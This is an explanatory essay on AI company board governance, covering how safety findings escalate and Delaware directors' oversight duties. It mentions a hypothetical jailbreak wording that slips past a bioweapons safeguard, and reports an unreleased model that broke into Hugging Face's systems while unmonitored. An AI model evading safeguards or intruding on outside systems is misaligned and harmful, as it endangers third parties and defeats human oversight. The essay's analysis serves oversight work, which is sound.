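# How AI company boards should handle safety warnings: advisory briefings and binding escalation

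## Boards, safety findings and the two meanings of binding escalation

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, oversees the managers who run the business, and answers to the shareholders. At companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), the board also oversees decisions about whether a new model is safe enough to release.

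Directors rarely discover dangers themselves. Employees test the models, auditors check the company's procedures, and outside evaluators look for what both have missed. Any of them may come across a safety finding, which is a test result, incident, audit result or reasoned objection suggesting that a model or company practice is more dangerous than people had assumed. Escalation means passing the finding to someone with more authority. Most findings need not go far, because an engineer fixes the fault. The difficult ones would disrupt management's plans, for example by delaying a launch, and the managers affected often decide how far up those findings go.

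Since September 2023, AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it then requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight contained conditions for halting a release, and ten described some form of internal or external oversight. Companies differ on who decides whether a condition for halting has been met.

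### Who decides what

At OpenAI, a safety team designs and runs the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews the results for each release that the safety framework covers and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), that recommendation is not binding, and the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair and may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

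The framework firmly requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. But management makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient, unless the board steps in. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison of AI companies' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, urged OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the advisory group.

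*Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the same institute, describes how other developers' arrangements differed as of late 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead, and the decision then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company proceeded. Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet, had internal councils review its response plans.

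Boards usually hand detailed work to committees of a few directors. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its board's Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. The board may also reverse a decision by the chief executive.

Whoever chooses a company's directors stands above its board. In an ordinary company the shareholders choose them, and a single shareholder with most of the votes can replace the board. AI companies have added unusual bodies at this level. Anthropic's trust can elect and remove some of its directors. At OpenAI a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, stands above OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects).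 The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules. A third board, at OpenAI Ireland, oversees the same class of risks under European law. The boards of the nonprofit and the corporation overlap considerably, and the OpenAI Foundation lists Bret Taylor as chair of both.

These roles may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, though the May 2026 document still refers readers to the old version for how the company decides on releases.

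### What directors can do, and what they know

A board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, is a clumsy one. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days after protests from staff and the public, and directors who had voted against him left the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats the episode as a warning about the information boards receive. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important facts from them and lied, although Schuett cautions that many details never became public.

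Directors can also approve or reject policies. According to Schuett, Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's safety framework. OpenAI's rule for its *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser. Staff present material changes to the safety committee "for oversight", which leaves open whether the committee must agree. Directors can also stop a particular release, a narrower step than removing the person who proposed it.

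To use any of these powers, a board must know when they are needed. Most directors are not employees. They work part-time and learn about the company largely from its executives, who, Schuett writes, might tell the board only what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (here the board) is responsible for the outcome, but the agent (here management) does the work and knows more about it. The problem matters more for a board than for most supervisors because, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out, no other body inside the company oversees senior management's decisions.

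Banks and many listed companies respond with what the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, calls the Three Lines Model. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies it to organisations that provide AI:

- **Those who run the risk.** The department that develops and operates the AI system is responsible for managing the dangers it creates.
- **Those who check it.** A risk management department helps the developers, but also monitors and challenges them.
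- **Independent audit.** Internal auditors take no part in operations. They examine whether the developers and the risk managers are doing their jobs, and they report to the board.

Schuett illustrates the difference between risk managers and auditors with two reports to the same board. The chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that estimate, for example if the method behind it is flawed. The model has its critics, and it works only if the separation is real. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group acts as a risk manager, but the executives whose plans it reviews appoint its members. Management can also reorganise such functions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes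 this and says the team still exists.

Outside evaluators are separate from all three lines. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their staff work inside the company as embedded assessors, with access to its internal systems and employees. They add a source of findings that does not depend on the company's own testers.

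### One finding, ten days before launch

Suppose a tester is working on a model that the company will launch in ten days. A safeguard should make the model refuse to help anyone build a biological weapon, but the tester finds a new wording of the request that gets past it in several of forty attempts. The steps below follow OpenAI's published procedure, and at each one someone could soften, delay or drop the finding.

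A company that underestimates a model may have no warning to escalate, because a safety finding exists only if somebody runs the test that produces it. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

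Next, the tester must decide to write the result down and insist that it be taken seriously. The people who evaluate a model during training often also build it, and Schuett argues that their wish to ship quickly may lead them, consciously or not, to play down a worrying result. Fear can have the same effect. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a contested event, but no rule about boards can by itself address a concern that an employee keeps to herself.

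Suppose the tester reports the failure on the same day. Her team leader asks her to repeat the test, which is sensible, and three days pass. OpenAI has promised to validate any reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working and to review whether its safeguards are sufficient, but the promise has no deadline.

With a week left, the team writes a Safeguards Report for the advisory group. The report should cover how severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information. An author can meet all these requirements and still weaken the message, for example by changing "the safeguard failed in four attempts out of forty" to "the safeguard is robust under most conditions" and putting the failures in an appendix.

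The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. If members disagree, the chair decides, so a minority's objection may go no further. A request for more evaluation does not automatically delay the launch, and the chief executive may decide before the results arrive. However, the company documents the group's decision and reasoning, employees can request a summary, and a fast track exists for risks that develop suddenly.

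Three days before launch, the chief executive reads the recommendation and accepts the remaining risk on condition that engineers repair the safeguard within a week of release. He may be right, but the finding is now also evidence about the quality of his own decision, which matters for where the finding goes next.

OpenAI's leadership briefs the safety committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The people who decided to go ahead therefore also write the account that directors use to judge that decision, and a failed test may be only one line in it. The committee can require further reports, but directors will ask for one only if they suspect a problem. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not specify which findings must reach directors or by when. If users discovered the same weakness after launch, the company would follow a separate incident plan.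 The published summary of that plan provides for notifying "appropriate internal teams" and, where the law requires it, outside authorities, but does not mention directors.

The board is the last place where a safety finding can be missed or set aside. Directors may overlook the line that reports it, accept an assurance that a fix is coming, or postpone the discussion to a meeting after the launch.

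Some of this filtering is necessary because a large developer produces more test results than any board could read. Schuett also describes the "assurance fatigue" that sets in when directors receive many uncoordinated reports. But an important result can get lost at the same steps that remove trivial ones.

### Two questions inside one word

Calls for "binding" escalation run together two separate questions. Must the finding go to the board? And once it is there, must anything happen?

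A mandatory escalation rule requires only that the company send specified kinds of findings to the board by a deadline, whatever management prefers. The rule needs a trigger, which is the event or threshold that activates it, such as the failure of any safeguard against biological weapons in a pre-launch test. Suppose a company adopts that trigger and gives staff 48 hours to notify the safety committee. The tester's result now reaches the directors eight days before launch. If the rule requires nothing more, they can treat the result as advice and take no action.

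A company could also do the reverse, making the consequence mandatory but leaving the reporting to management's discretion. For example, it could require a launch to stop whenever management reports a "serious" safeguard failure to the board, but let management decide which failures are serious.

What happens on arrival is a matter of degree. The table applies four degrees of force to the failed safeguard.

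| Degree of force | What it means | If the directors do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The board is informed and owes no response | The launch goes ahead | The chief executive tells the committee about the failed test, and the meeting moves on |
| Required response | The board must decide and give written reasons by a deadline, but may decide either way | The directors have broken the rule; the launch waits only if the rule provides for that | The committee has five days to explain in writing why the launch should or should not proceed |
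| Veto | The board or a committee may stop the action | The launch goes ahead | The committee reads the result and votes to postpone |
| Automatic hold | The action stops when the finding is made and resumes only if the board or a committee approves | The launch stays stopped | The failed test suspends the launch until the committee votes to resume it |

A veto gives directors considerable power, but they have no duty to use it or to explain why they didn't. A required response forces them to take a position, though it gives the tester no assurance about which one.

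Real arrangements combine these elements. The one OpenAI announced in 2024 combines a briefing with a veto: leadership informs the committee about major releases, and the committee may then delay them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, comes closer to a hold. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This differs from an automatic hold because work would resume once the document was produced, without waiting for the directors.

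A company can also stop work without such a rule. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability, Constantin reported. An automatic hold would have required the pause even if management had wanted to continue, and would have left the decision to resume with the board or its committee.

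## What the law expects of directors who receive a safety warning

If a board never hears of a failed safety test, or hears of it and does nothing, shareholders may sue to make the directors pay for the damage. The shareholders' chances of winning depend mostly on the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties wherever the boards meet.

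### Honest mistakes and bad faith

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith and in the company's interest. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out disastrously, if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. Directors who had to pay for every bad outcome would stop taking risks that shareholders want them to take.

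Delaware also allows a company's charter to include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care but cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. A director who skims a report on a failed safeguard, or too readily believes that engineers will fix it, has been careless, perhaps grossly, but she will usually owe nothing if the charter has this clause. To recover money from her, shareholders have to show that she knew she was not doing her job.

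### A duty to find out

Directors once had a good argument that they did not have to look for wrongdoing. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held, in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a system of "espionage" to uncover it. They had to respond to warnings that reached them, but apparently did not have to set up a system for receiving them.

Allen (1996) wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has reporting systems that bring timely and accurate information to management and the board. The level of detail was a matter of business judgment. Employees of Caremark, a health care company, had allegedly broken federal and state laws, and Chancellor William Allen had only to decide whether to approve a settlement. He wrote that liability would require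 a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, partly because a lower standard might discourage qualified people from serving on boards.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning ten years later. In the case that Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, decided for the court, a bank had paid $50 million after its employees failed to comply with a federal law on reporting suspicious transactions. The shareholders lost, because the board had set up a compliance programme and received periodic reports on it. But the court fixed two ways in which directors can breach their oversight duty, which lawyers call the two prongs of *Caremark*:

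- The directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They had a system, but consciously failed to monitor it, and so disabled themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) called the resulting lawsuits information-systems claims, which allege that the board had no means of hearing about a danger, and red-flags claims, which allege that the board heard about a danger and chose not to respond. Both allege disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect the directors. *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (Weinstein, Richter and Ranga) adds that the company's liability insurance may not cover them either.

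The two claims roughly match the two questions about binding escalation: whether a finding must reach the board, and whether anything must happen once it does. The courts set a loose standard on both. Directors must try to build a reporting system, and they must not knowingly ignore what they learn from it.

### Blue Bell: what the board never discussed

Until 2019 it was unclear how little a board could do and still claim to have an oversight system. *Marchand v. Barnhill* tested this in a shareholder's suit concerning Blue Bell, a Texas company that made little besides ice cream. In early 2015 listeria, a bacterium that can be fatal, spread from the company's plants into its products. Eight people in Kansas and Texas fell ill, and three of them died. Chief Justice Strine (2019) set out the facts as the shareholder alleged them, because a court must assume that the allegations are true when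 it decides whether a case may proceed.

Management had received warnings for years. From 2009, federal and state inspectors found condensation dripping into cartons, open containers of ingredients, and equipment left on the floor. The company's own tests detected listeria five times in 2013 and ten in 2014. In January 2014, an outside laboratory reported two positive results from the Oklahoma plant within five days. The board met on January 29, less than a week after the second result, and the minutes record no discussion of either result.

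The directors did hear good news. In April 2014, when some tests showed bacteria far above legal limits, the minutes record a brief discussion of plant operations and a favourable report from the state's environmental regulator. In September, in its only discussion of food safety before the recall, the board heard from a vice president that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

On February 13, 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its samples. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. The company began a limited recall on February 23, and the directors first heard about the problem two days later. They left the response to management. In late March, after a second recall, they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive, management and employees. By April 20 the company had recalled all its products. It shut its plants,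 laid off more than a third of its workforce and, short of cash, accepted an investment that diluted the existing shareholders.

The trial court dismissed the shareholder's suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside audits and government inspections, and its managers regularly told the board about operations. The judge concluded that the shareholder was complaining about how well a system had worked, which is not enough to sustain the suit.

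The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. Strine pointed out that these safeguards all belonged to management. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time on its agenda for food safety, and no protocol requiring managers to pass on important safety reports. If general talk about operations counted as oversight, he wrote, *Caremark* would be a "chimera", because managers mention some operational matter at every company's board meetings.

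Strine called food safety "mission critical" for the company, which could not survive unless customers trusted that its only product was safe. Directors have wide freedom to design their oversight, but they must make an effort to oversee the risk at the centre of the business.

The complaint succeeded because it described, in substance, a board that had "no system of mandatory reporting" and learned about safety only what management chose to tell it. But the court did not require a mandatory escalation rule. Strine observed that boards usually defeat such claims by pointing to a relevant committee, a regular protocol for reports, or outside auditors and consultants. Any of these may be enough, and the court does not ask afterwards whether a better system would have caught the problem.

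In a more recent case, directors of Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, argued that the board must have discussed compliance with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements because the subject was so important, even though the minutes did not mention it. The judge rejected this argument and allowed the claim to continue, according to *Chancery Court Lets Bankruptcy Admin Press Suit Against Ex Pharma DOs* (2025).

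### Warnings that reached the directors

Clovis Oncology had the committee that Blue Bell lacked, and its board discussed Roci, its most promising cancer drug, at every meeting. In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Slights (2019) therefore saw little chance of success for an information-systems claim. The shareholders' stronger argument was that the directors had received the warning.

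Clovis was racing a competitor to market. It had promised that its clinical trial would follow a standard protocol, which, according to the complaint, counted a tumour as shrunk only if a second scan confirmed it. Management also counted unconfirmed results and told investors that about 60% of patients had responded. Slides shown to the board marked the figures as "unconfirmed", and one compared Clovis's mix of confirmed and unconfirmed results with the competitor's confirmed ones. The directors, several of them experts in medicine or drug development, allegedly did nothing. When Clovis published the confirmed rate, as low as 28%, its shares fell 70% and it lost more than $1 billion in market value.

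The directors disputed that the protocol required confirmation, but Slights let the red-flags claim proceed. Clovis could have chosen a different protocol, but once it chose this one, the FDA expected the company to follow it, and departing from it endangered the drug's approval. A company that adopts a testing standard and reports results against it therefore gives its directors something specific to monitor.

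A board may also respond too slowly. Regions Bank charged customers overdraft fees on purchases even when they had enough money at the time they bought something. In November 2019 its directors received a draft complaint from Jeffrey Lee, a dismissed in-house lawyer, who said he had told management the fees were illegal and that executives were keeping the fees until they found replacement revenue. The board hired a law firm. The bank stopped charging the fees in July 2021 and later paid $191 million to settle with the federal consumer regulator.

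The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the shareholder's suit to proceed in *Brewer v. Turner* (2025). The directors argued that they had responded, only more slowly than the shareholder wanted. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick answered that delay can be deliberate, and that knowingly postponing an end to illegal conduct supports an inference of bad faith. Hiring a lawyer was sensible but not enough. The bank had redacted most of the law firm's memorandum before handing it over, so the directors could not use its contents to show that they had followed good advice. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) refused to hear an early appeal in December, so the case can continue.

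McCormick also decided what counted as a red flag. Morris James' *Brewer v. Turner* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that letters from senators did not count because they mainly sought information, and that a settlement with another bank did not count because it involved a different law. Lee's complaint did count because it named the practice, explained why it was illegal, and came from someone whose job had been to judge legal risk. According to Weinstein and colleagues, courts have often declined to treat whistleblowers' complaints as red flags, because an accusation does not prove wrongdoing.

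The warning can come from outside the company. Weinstein and colleagues cite *Garfield v. Allen* (2022), in which a shareholder's letter to the board put the directors on notice. By that reasoning, an outside evaluator or a dismissed employee who writes to an AI company's directors can create a red flag if the letter is specific enough. A tester's log with dates and failure rates would do this better than a general warning that the company is moving too fast.

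### Executives who keep findings to themselves

A board that relies on managers for information needs a way to hold them responsible for withholding it. A suit alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, had ignored widespread sexual harassment and committed some of it himself. He argued that only directors had an oversight duty. Laster ruled that officers (a company's senior executives) owe the duty too. They must try to gather the information their job requires, and deal with red flags or report them upwards.

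An officer's duty depends on the job. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while most other officers are responsible for their own departments, although an especially serious danger might oblige an officer to speak up about another department. At an AI developer, the duty would apply to the head of safety who sees that a safeguard has failed and to the chief executive who accepts the remaining risk.

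Laster also relied on the older law of agency, which requires people who act for someone else to pass on facts that person would want to know. An earlier Delaware decision applied this rule to executives who fail to share important information with their superiors or the board, and held that gross negligence can be enough for liability. An officer who carelessly does not report a failed test may therefore face a greater risk of liability than a director who never learns of it. Since August 2022, companies have been able to add exculpation clauses for officers, but these do not cover claims made by the company or on its behalf.

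The McDonald's directors fared better than Fairhurst: Laster dismissed the claim against them in a separate ruling. They had discussed the harassment complaints, revised policies and brought in outside experts. A "weak, inadequate, or even grossly negligent" response does not amount to bad faith, according to the passage quoted in BCLP's *Recent Delaware cases clarify Caremark oversight duties for directors and executive officers*. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an officer's report. If an executive tells the safety committee that a safeguard works, and the members have no reason to doubt it, the executive may be liable even though the members are not.

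### Why most claims fail

Judges have repeatedly called an oversight claim perhaps the hardest in company law to win. The main obstacle is that shareholders must point to facts suggesting bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were neglecting their duty. In 2015, a court dismissed an oversight claim against General Motors' directors, even though defects in the company's cars had killed and injured customers. The company had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the plaintiffs were essentially complaining that it should have had a better one.

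Courts also treat breaking the law differently from taking a business risk. A board may take the company into a dangerous market, but it has no discretion to have the company commit crimes, even profitable ones. Slights noted that directors are more likely to face liability when the company violates a legal requirement than when an ordinary business risk materialises. Citigroup's directors, for example, escaped liability for billions of dollars in losses on subprime mortgages. The scooter maker Segway accused its former president of ignoring customer problems and not telling the board about them. The court dismissed that claim too, according to Potter Anderson's *Segway Inc. v. Hong Cai*, because the complaint did not show bad faith or even any wrongdoing.

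Directors owe this duty to the company, so a shareholder must normally sue through a derivative suit, which asserts the company's claim and returns any money to the company. The board controls such claims. To bypass the board, a shareholder must show, with specific facts, that at least half of the current directors could not judge the matter impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. The test is no easier for creditors. In May 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by the bank CIBC because its complaint lacked facts that would call the directors' good faith into question.

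A claim that survives an initial motion to dismiss can still end before trial. When AmerisourceBergen's board faced a suit alleging that directors had ignored red flags, it appointed a new independent director as a one-person committee to decide whether the suit served the company's interests. He concluded that it did not, and in 2023 the court accepted his judgment and dismissed the case.

Shareholders usually start looking for specific facts by demanding company records. Clovis handed over about 3,000 pages and Regions about 20,000. Amendments to Delaware law in 2025 narrowed shareholders' right to demand these records. Weinstein and colleagues explain that a shareholder must now describe the request with "reasonable particularity" and that companies can restrict how recipients use the documents. They add that the changes may discourage oversight claims.

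The amended statute gives priority to formal documents, including board minutes and the papers directors received in connection with actions they took. These would not ordinarily include a tester's message to her team leader. They would probably include the message if it were attached to a paper the safety committee voted on, but they might not include a briefing that led to no action. Whether a shareholder ever sees a finding can therefore depend on how it was reported inside the company.

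Lawyers disagree about how far the courts have moved. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark claim to proceed beyond motion* notes that the claims against Teligent's and Regions' directors both survived within a single month. Weinstein and colleagues think judges have taken a broader approach in recent years but still let claims through only when the facts look extreme. Academic disagreement is older, and Strine acknowledged that some scholars want *Caremark* to demand more of boards. Laster, meanwhile, cites two practising lawyers who argued in 2010 against expanding directors' and officers' personal liability.

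### When an AI model is dangerous but legal

None of these decisions concerned an AI developer, so applying them to one involves some guesswork. But it seems clear that a company that earns most of its money from AI models resembles Blue Bell, and that the danger of a model helping someone commit mass murder is at least as central to its business as listeria was to Blue Bell's. A board with no committee, schedule or reporting protocol for that danger would therefore be taking a considerable legal risk.

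The outcome is less clear if the directors have such a system, receive a warning and release the model anyway without breaking any law. Strine described food safety as an issue of both consumer safety and legal compliance, and federal law regulated Blue Bell's plants. The Clovis and Regions cases also involved regulators' requirements, and the Boeing case concerned the 737 MAX, a heavily regulated product. A shareholder could argue that a threat to many lives is mission critical whether or not a statute covers it. The directors would reply that they had weighed a business risk, and under the existing cases they would have the stronger argument if they had actually weighed it.

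AI safety statutes weaken that reply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law, much as Clovis did when it departed from a protocol it had chosen. But filing the required documents would not be enough to clear the directors. Blue Bell complied with many food regulations, and Strine held that this was little evidence that its board was monitoring safety.

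How much the statute adds depends on the commitments in a company's framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the chief executive judge whether safeguards are sufficient, so a shareholder may struggle to identify a breach if the chief executive follows the procedure and accepts the remaining risk. A commitment not to release a model after a failed biological-weapons test until the safety committee approves would be much easier to enforce.

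Statutes of this kind also leave a gap in the remedies for a breach of the oversight duty. A derivative suit compensates the company for its own losses, which lawyers call the corporate trauma, so people harmed by a model cannot use the duty to recover anything for themselves. The suit also comes only after harm, so a near miss does not support a claim for damages, even if the board behaved exactly as it would have before a catastrophe. The duty may still deter directors in advance.

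### What public benefit status adds

The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation gives its directors firmer ground for delaying a profitable release. An ordinary board can also justify a delay, usually by arguing that an accident would harm the company in the long run. The directors of a public benefit corporation can say openly that they are protecting people outside it. (OpenAI's charter goes further and tells directors to consider only its mission on safety and security questions.)

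Public benefit status is much harder to use against directors who decline to delay. Under the Delaware statute, directors meet their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. They owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors who had no conflict of interest do not act in bad faith by failing to strike the required balance, so an exculpation clause can still protect them.

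Few people can enforce the balance. Users, employees and possible victims have no right to sue over it. Shareholders can sue only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would be worth $10 billion, so listing on a stock exchange would let far more shareholders sue.

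The ordinary oversight duty still applies, regardless of these thresholds. AI companies often include safety in the mission written into their charters, which could help a shareholder argue that safety was mission critical. But Strine used that phrase for what the business needed to survive, and it is unsettled whether a stated public purpose also qualifies.

### One ignored warning, with and without a rule

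In the earlier example, a tester found that the model's biological-weapons safeguard failed in four of forty attempts. Suppose the company launched the model on schedule, someone used it to make a weapon, and the company paid $300 million in settlements. A shareholder then obtains the board's records and sues.

In the first version, the company has no written escalation rule. Its safety committee receives a briefing before each major release, and the briefing for this one described the safeguard as "robust under most conditions". The minutes record a twenty-minute discussion. An information-systems claim would probably fail, because the committee existed and received reports. A red-flags claim would fail too, because nobody told the directors about the four failures. In the Regions case, McCormick likewise rejected several alleged warnings because the shareholder could not show that the board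 had learned of them. The AI company's shareholder could still accuse the executive who softened the result, but she would need evidence of what he knew and might not be able to get the messages that prove it.

Suppose the company had the 48-hour reporting rule for failed biological-weapons safeguards, and the committee had to answer in writing within five days. The case would then depend on who broke the rule.

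If an executive withheld the result, the rule is strong evidence against him, because he cannot claim he didn't know the directors wanted it. The directors are probably safe after a single breach. They would be less safe if the committee had gone a year without receiving a report, while the company tested dozens of models, and had never asked why.

If the committee received the result and ignored it, the shareholder has a dated warning, proof of delivery and a missed deadline. Together these suggest that the directors knew of the danger and consciously did nothing. Missing the deadline is not bad faith in itself, because an internal rule is not a law. The shareholder's argument would be much stronger if the company had put the rule in the framework that California requires it to follow.

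Finally, the committee might have read the result, questioned the testers and approved the launch with written reasons. The shareholder would then be challenging a business judgment, and would probably lose even if the reasons were poor. That would change if the record showed that the directors knew the launch was illegal and went ahead to avoid losing revenue.

Company lawyers could conclude from this comparison that a careful company should brief its directors orally and promise as little as possible. The directors who never saw the failed test are legally safer than those who saw it and did nothing. A written rule also creates documents, deadlines and opportunities for a breach, any of which could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

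As the objection says, a basic reporting system protects directors from liability for much of what they never hear. The law therefore gives boards a reason to set up some system, but much less reason to set up a good one. Relying on that protection is still risky for a company. Blue Bell's and Teligent's directors could not show from their records that they had overseen safety, and the courts inferred that they had not. A board also cannot count on staying ignorant, since an employee or evaluator can send it a detailed letter at any time. Without a procedure, the directors would then have to improvise a response that a judge may later examine day by day.

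Weinstein and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend keeping fuller minutes after a red flag, including the board's reasons if it decides that the warning was not serious. A required response produces that record routinely. The danger is that a company adopts rules it does not intend to keep. If five days is too short for the committee to question the testers, the rule should allow ten, or let the members extend the deadline by a recorded vote while the launch is on hold.

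## Deciding which findings go to the board and who delivers them

A company that adopts a mandatory escalation rule has to decide which findings the rule covers. If it covers too few, managers can keep a failed test from the directors without breaking the rule, but if it covers too many, directors receive so many reports that they stop reading them closely. The company also has to choose someone who will deliver the findings without softening them.

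### Writing a trigger

An escalation trigger has to work even when the people applying it would rather not escalate. The steps below address the delays and rewordings that weakened the tester's result in the ten days before launch.

1. List the decisions that directors could change, and ask what evidence would make a sensible director hesitate over each one. Releases are the obvious entry, but training and internal use belong on the list too. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).
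2. Describe an event that two people could check against the same record. "A serious safeguard failure" is too vague. "An answer that the test's written standard counts as harmful" leaves much less room, provided the team wrote the standard before it saw the answers.
3. Start the clock when somebody first records the result. If it starts when the company confirms the result, a manager can postpone the deadline by ordering one more test.
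4. Say who settles doubts. The safest arrangement lets any one of several named people, such as the tester, the head of safety or an outside assessor, send a finding up, and lets nobody hold it back.
5. Count a missing test as a finding. Otherwise a team can avoid bad results by not looking for them.
6. Try the draft on the past year's findings. If it would have sent the committee three hundred notices, narrow it. If it would have sent two and missed the incident that everyone now regrets, widen it.
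7. Let only the board's committee loosen the rule. Managers who can amend a trigger the week before a launch have no need to evade it.

### Six kinds of trigger

The deadlines in this table are suggestions. They are shortest where harm may already be spreading and longer where the company needs time to understand the finding.

| Trigger | Hard to evade if | Floods the board if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
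| A model crosses a capability threshold | The company must report whenever it cannot rule out a crossing | Every new model crosses the threshold | Five days, and before wider use of the model |
| A safeguard fails | The first recorded failure counts, whatever a repeat test finds | Every failure in an automated test counts | 48 hours |
| An incident occurs | The rule names events, such as a model entering an outside system, and leaves blame for later | It covers every outage and user complaint | 24 hours |
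| The company breaches its safety framework | The framework sets dates and names who must act | It covers late paperwork | Five days, or at once if a release is near |
| A safety lead objects in writing | The author alone decides to send it | Anyone may object to anything, in any form | 24 hours, and before the disputed action |
| An outside assessor disputes management's view | The assessor can write to the directors | It covers arguments about desks and passwords | Five days after the assessor first raises it |

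Researchers disagree about the measurements behind capability thresholds, which look like the most objective of these options. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

The wording of an escalation trigger can determine whether a close call reaches the board. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that covered, among other things, the danger of AI automating AI research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A case like this stays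 with management if the trigger is "when the company determines that a model has crossed the threshold", but goes to the board if the trigger is "when the company or an outside assessor cannot rule out a crossing". The second wording will produce some false alarms, but a developer builds only a few leading models a year, so directors can handle them.

Safeguard failures raise the opposite difficulty because there are so many of them. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts will fail about fifty times in an automated run of 50,000. Directors need to know if the failure rate is worse than the one last reported to them, or if someone has found a new way around the safeguard, but they don't need a notice of every failure.

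Outsiders often know about an incident before the board does, which makes it hard to hide but leaves the company less time to act. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with European AI law. It gives them between two and fifteen days to send regulators a first report on a serious incident, depending on the type of harm. Directors should hear about the incident before regulators do, and a 24-hour limit for telling the board would ensure this.

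A breach of the safety framework is easy to prove only if the framework is specific. OpenAI promises to validate evidence that a safeguard is not working but sets no deadline, so it would be hard to say when the company had broken that promise. Small breaches can wait to be reported to the board in a quarterly list.

A written objection doesn't require a measurement, so it is useful for dangers that no test covers. To limit the number of objections, a company can give the right to file them to a few named safety leads and ask for one page stating the action they oppose, their evidence, and what would change their minds. Other employees need their own channels. Management can undermine this process by appointing agreeable safety leads or intimidating the others. If a committee receives no objections during a year with several launches, it should ask the safety leads why.

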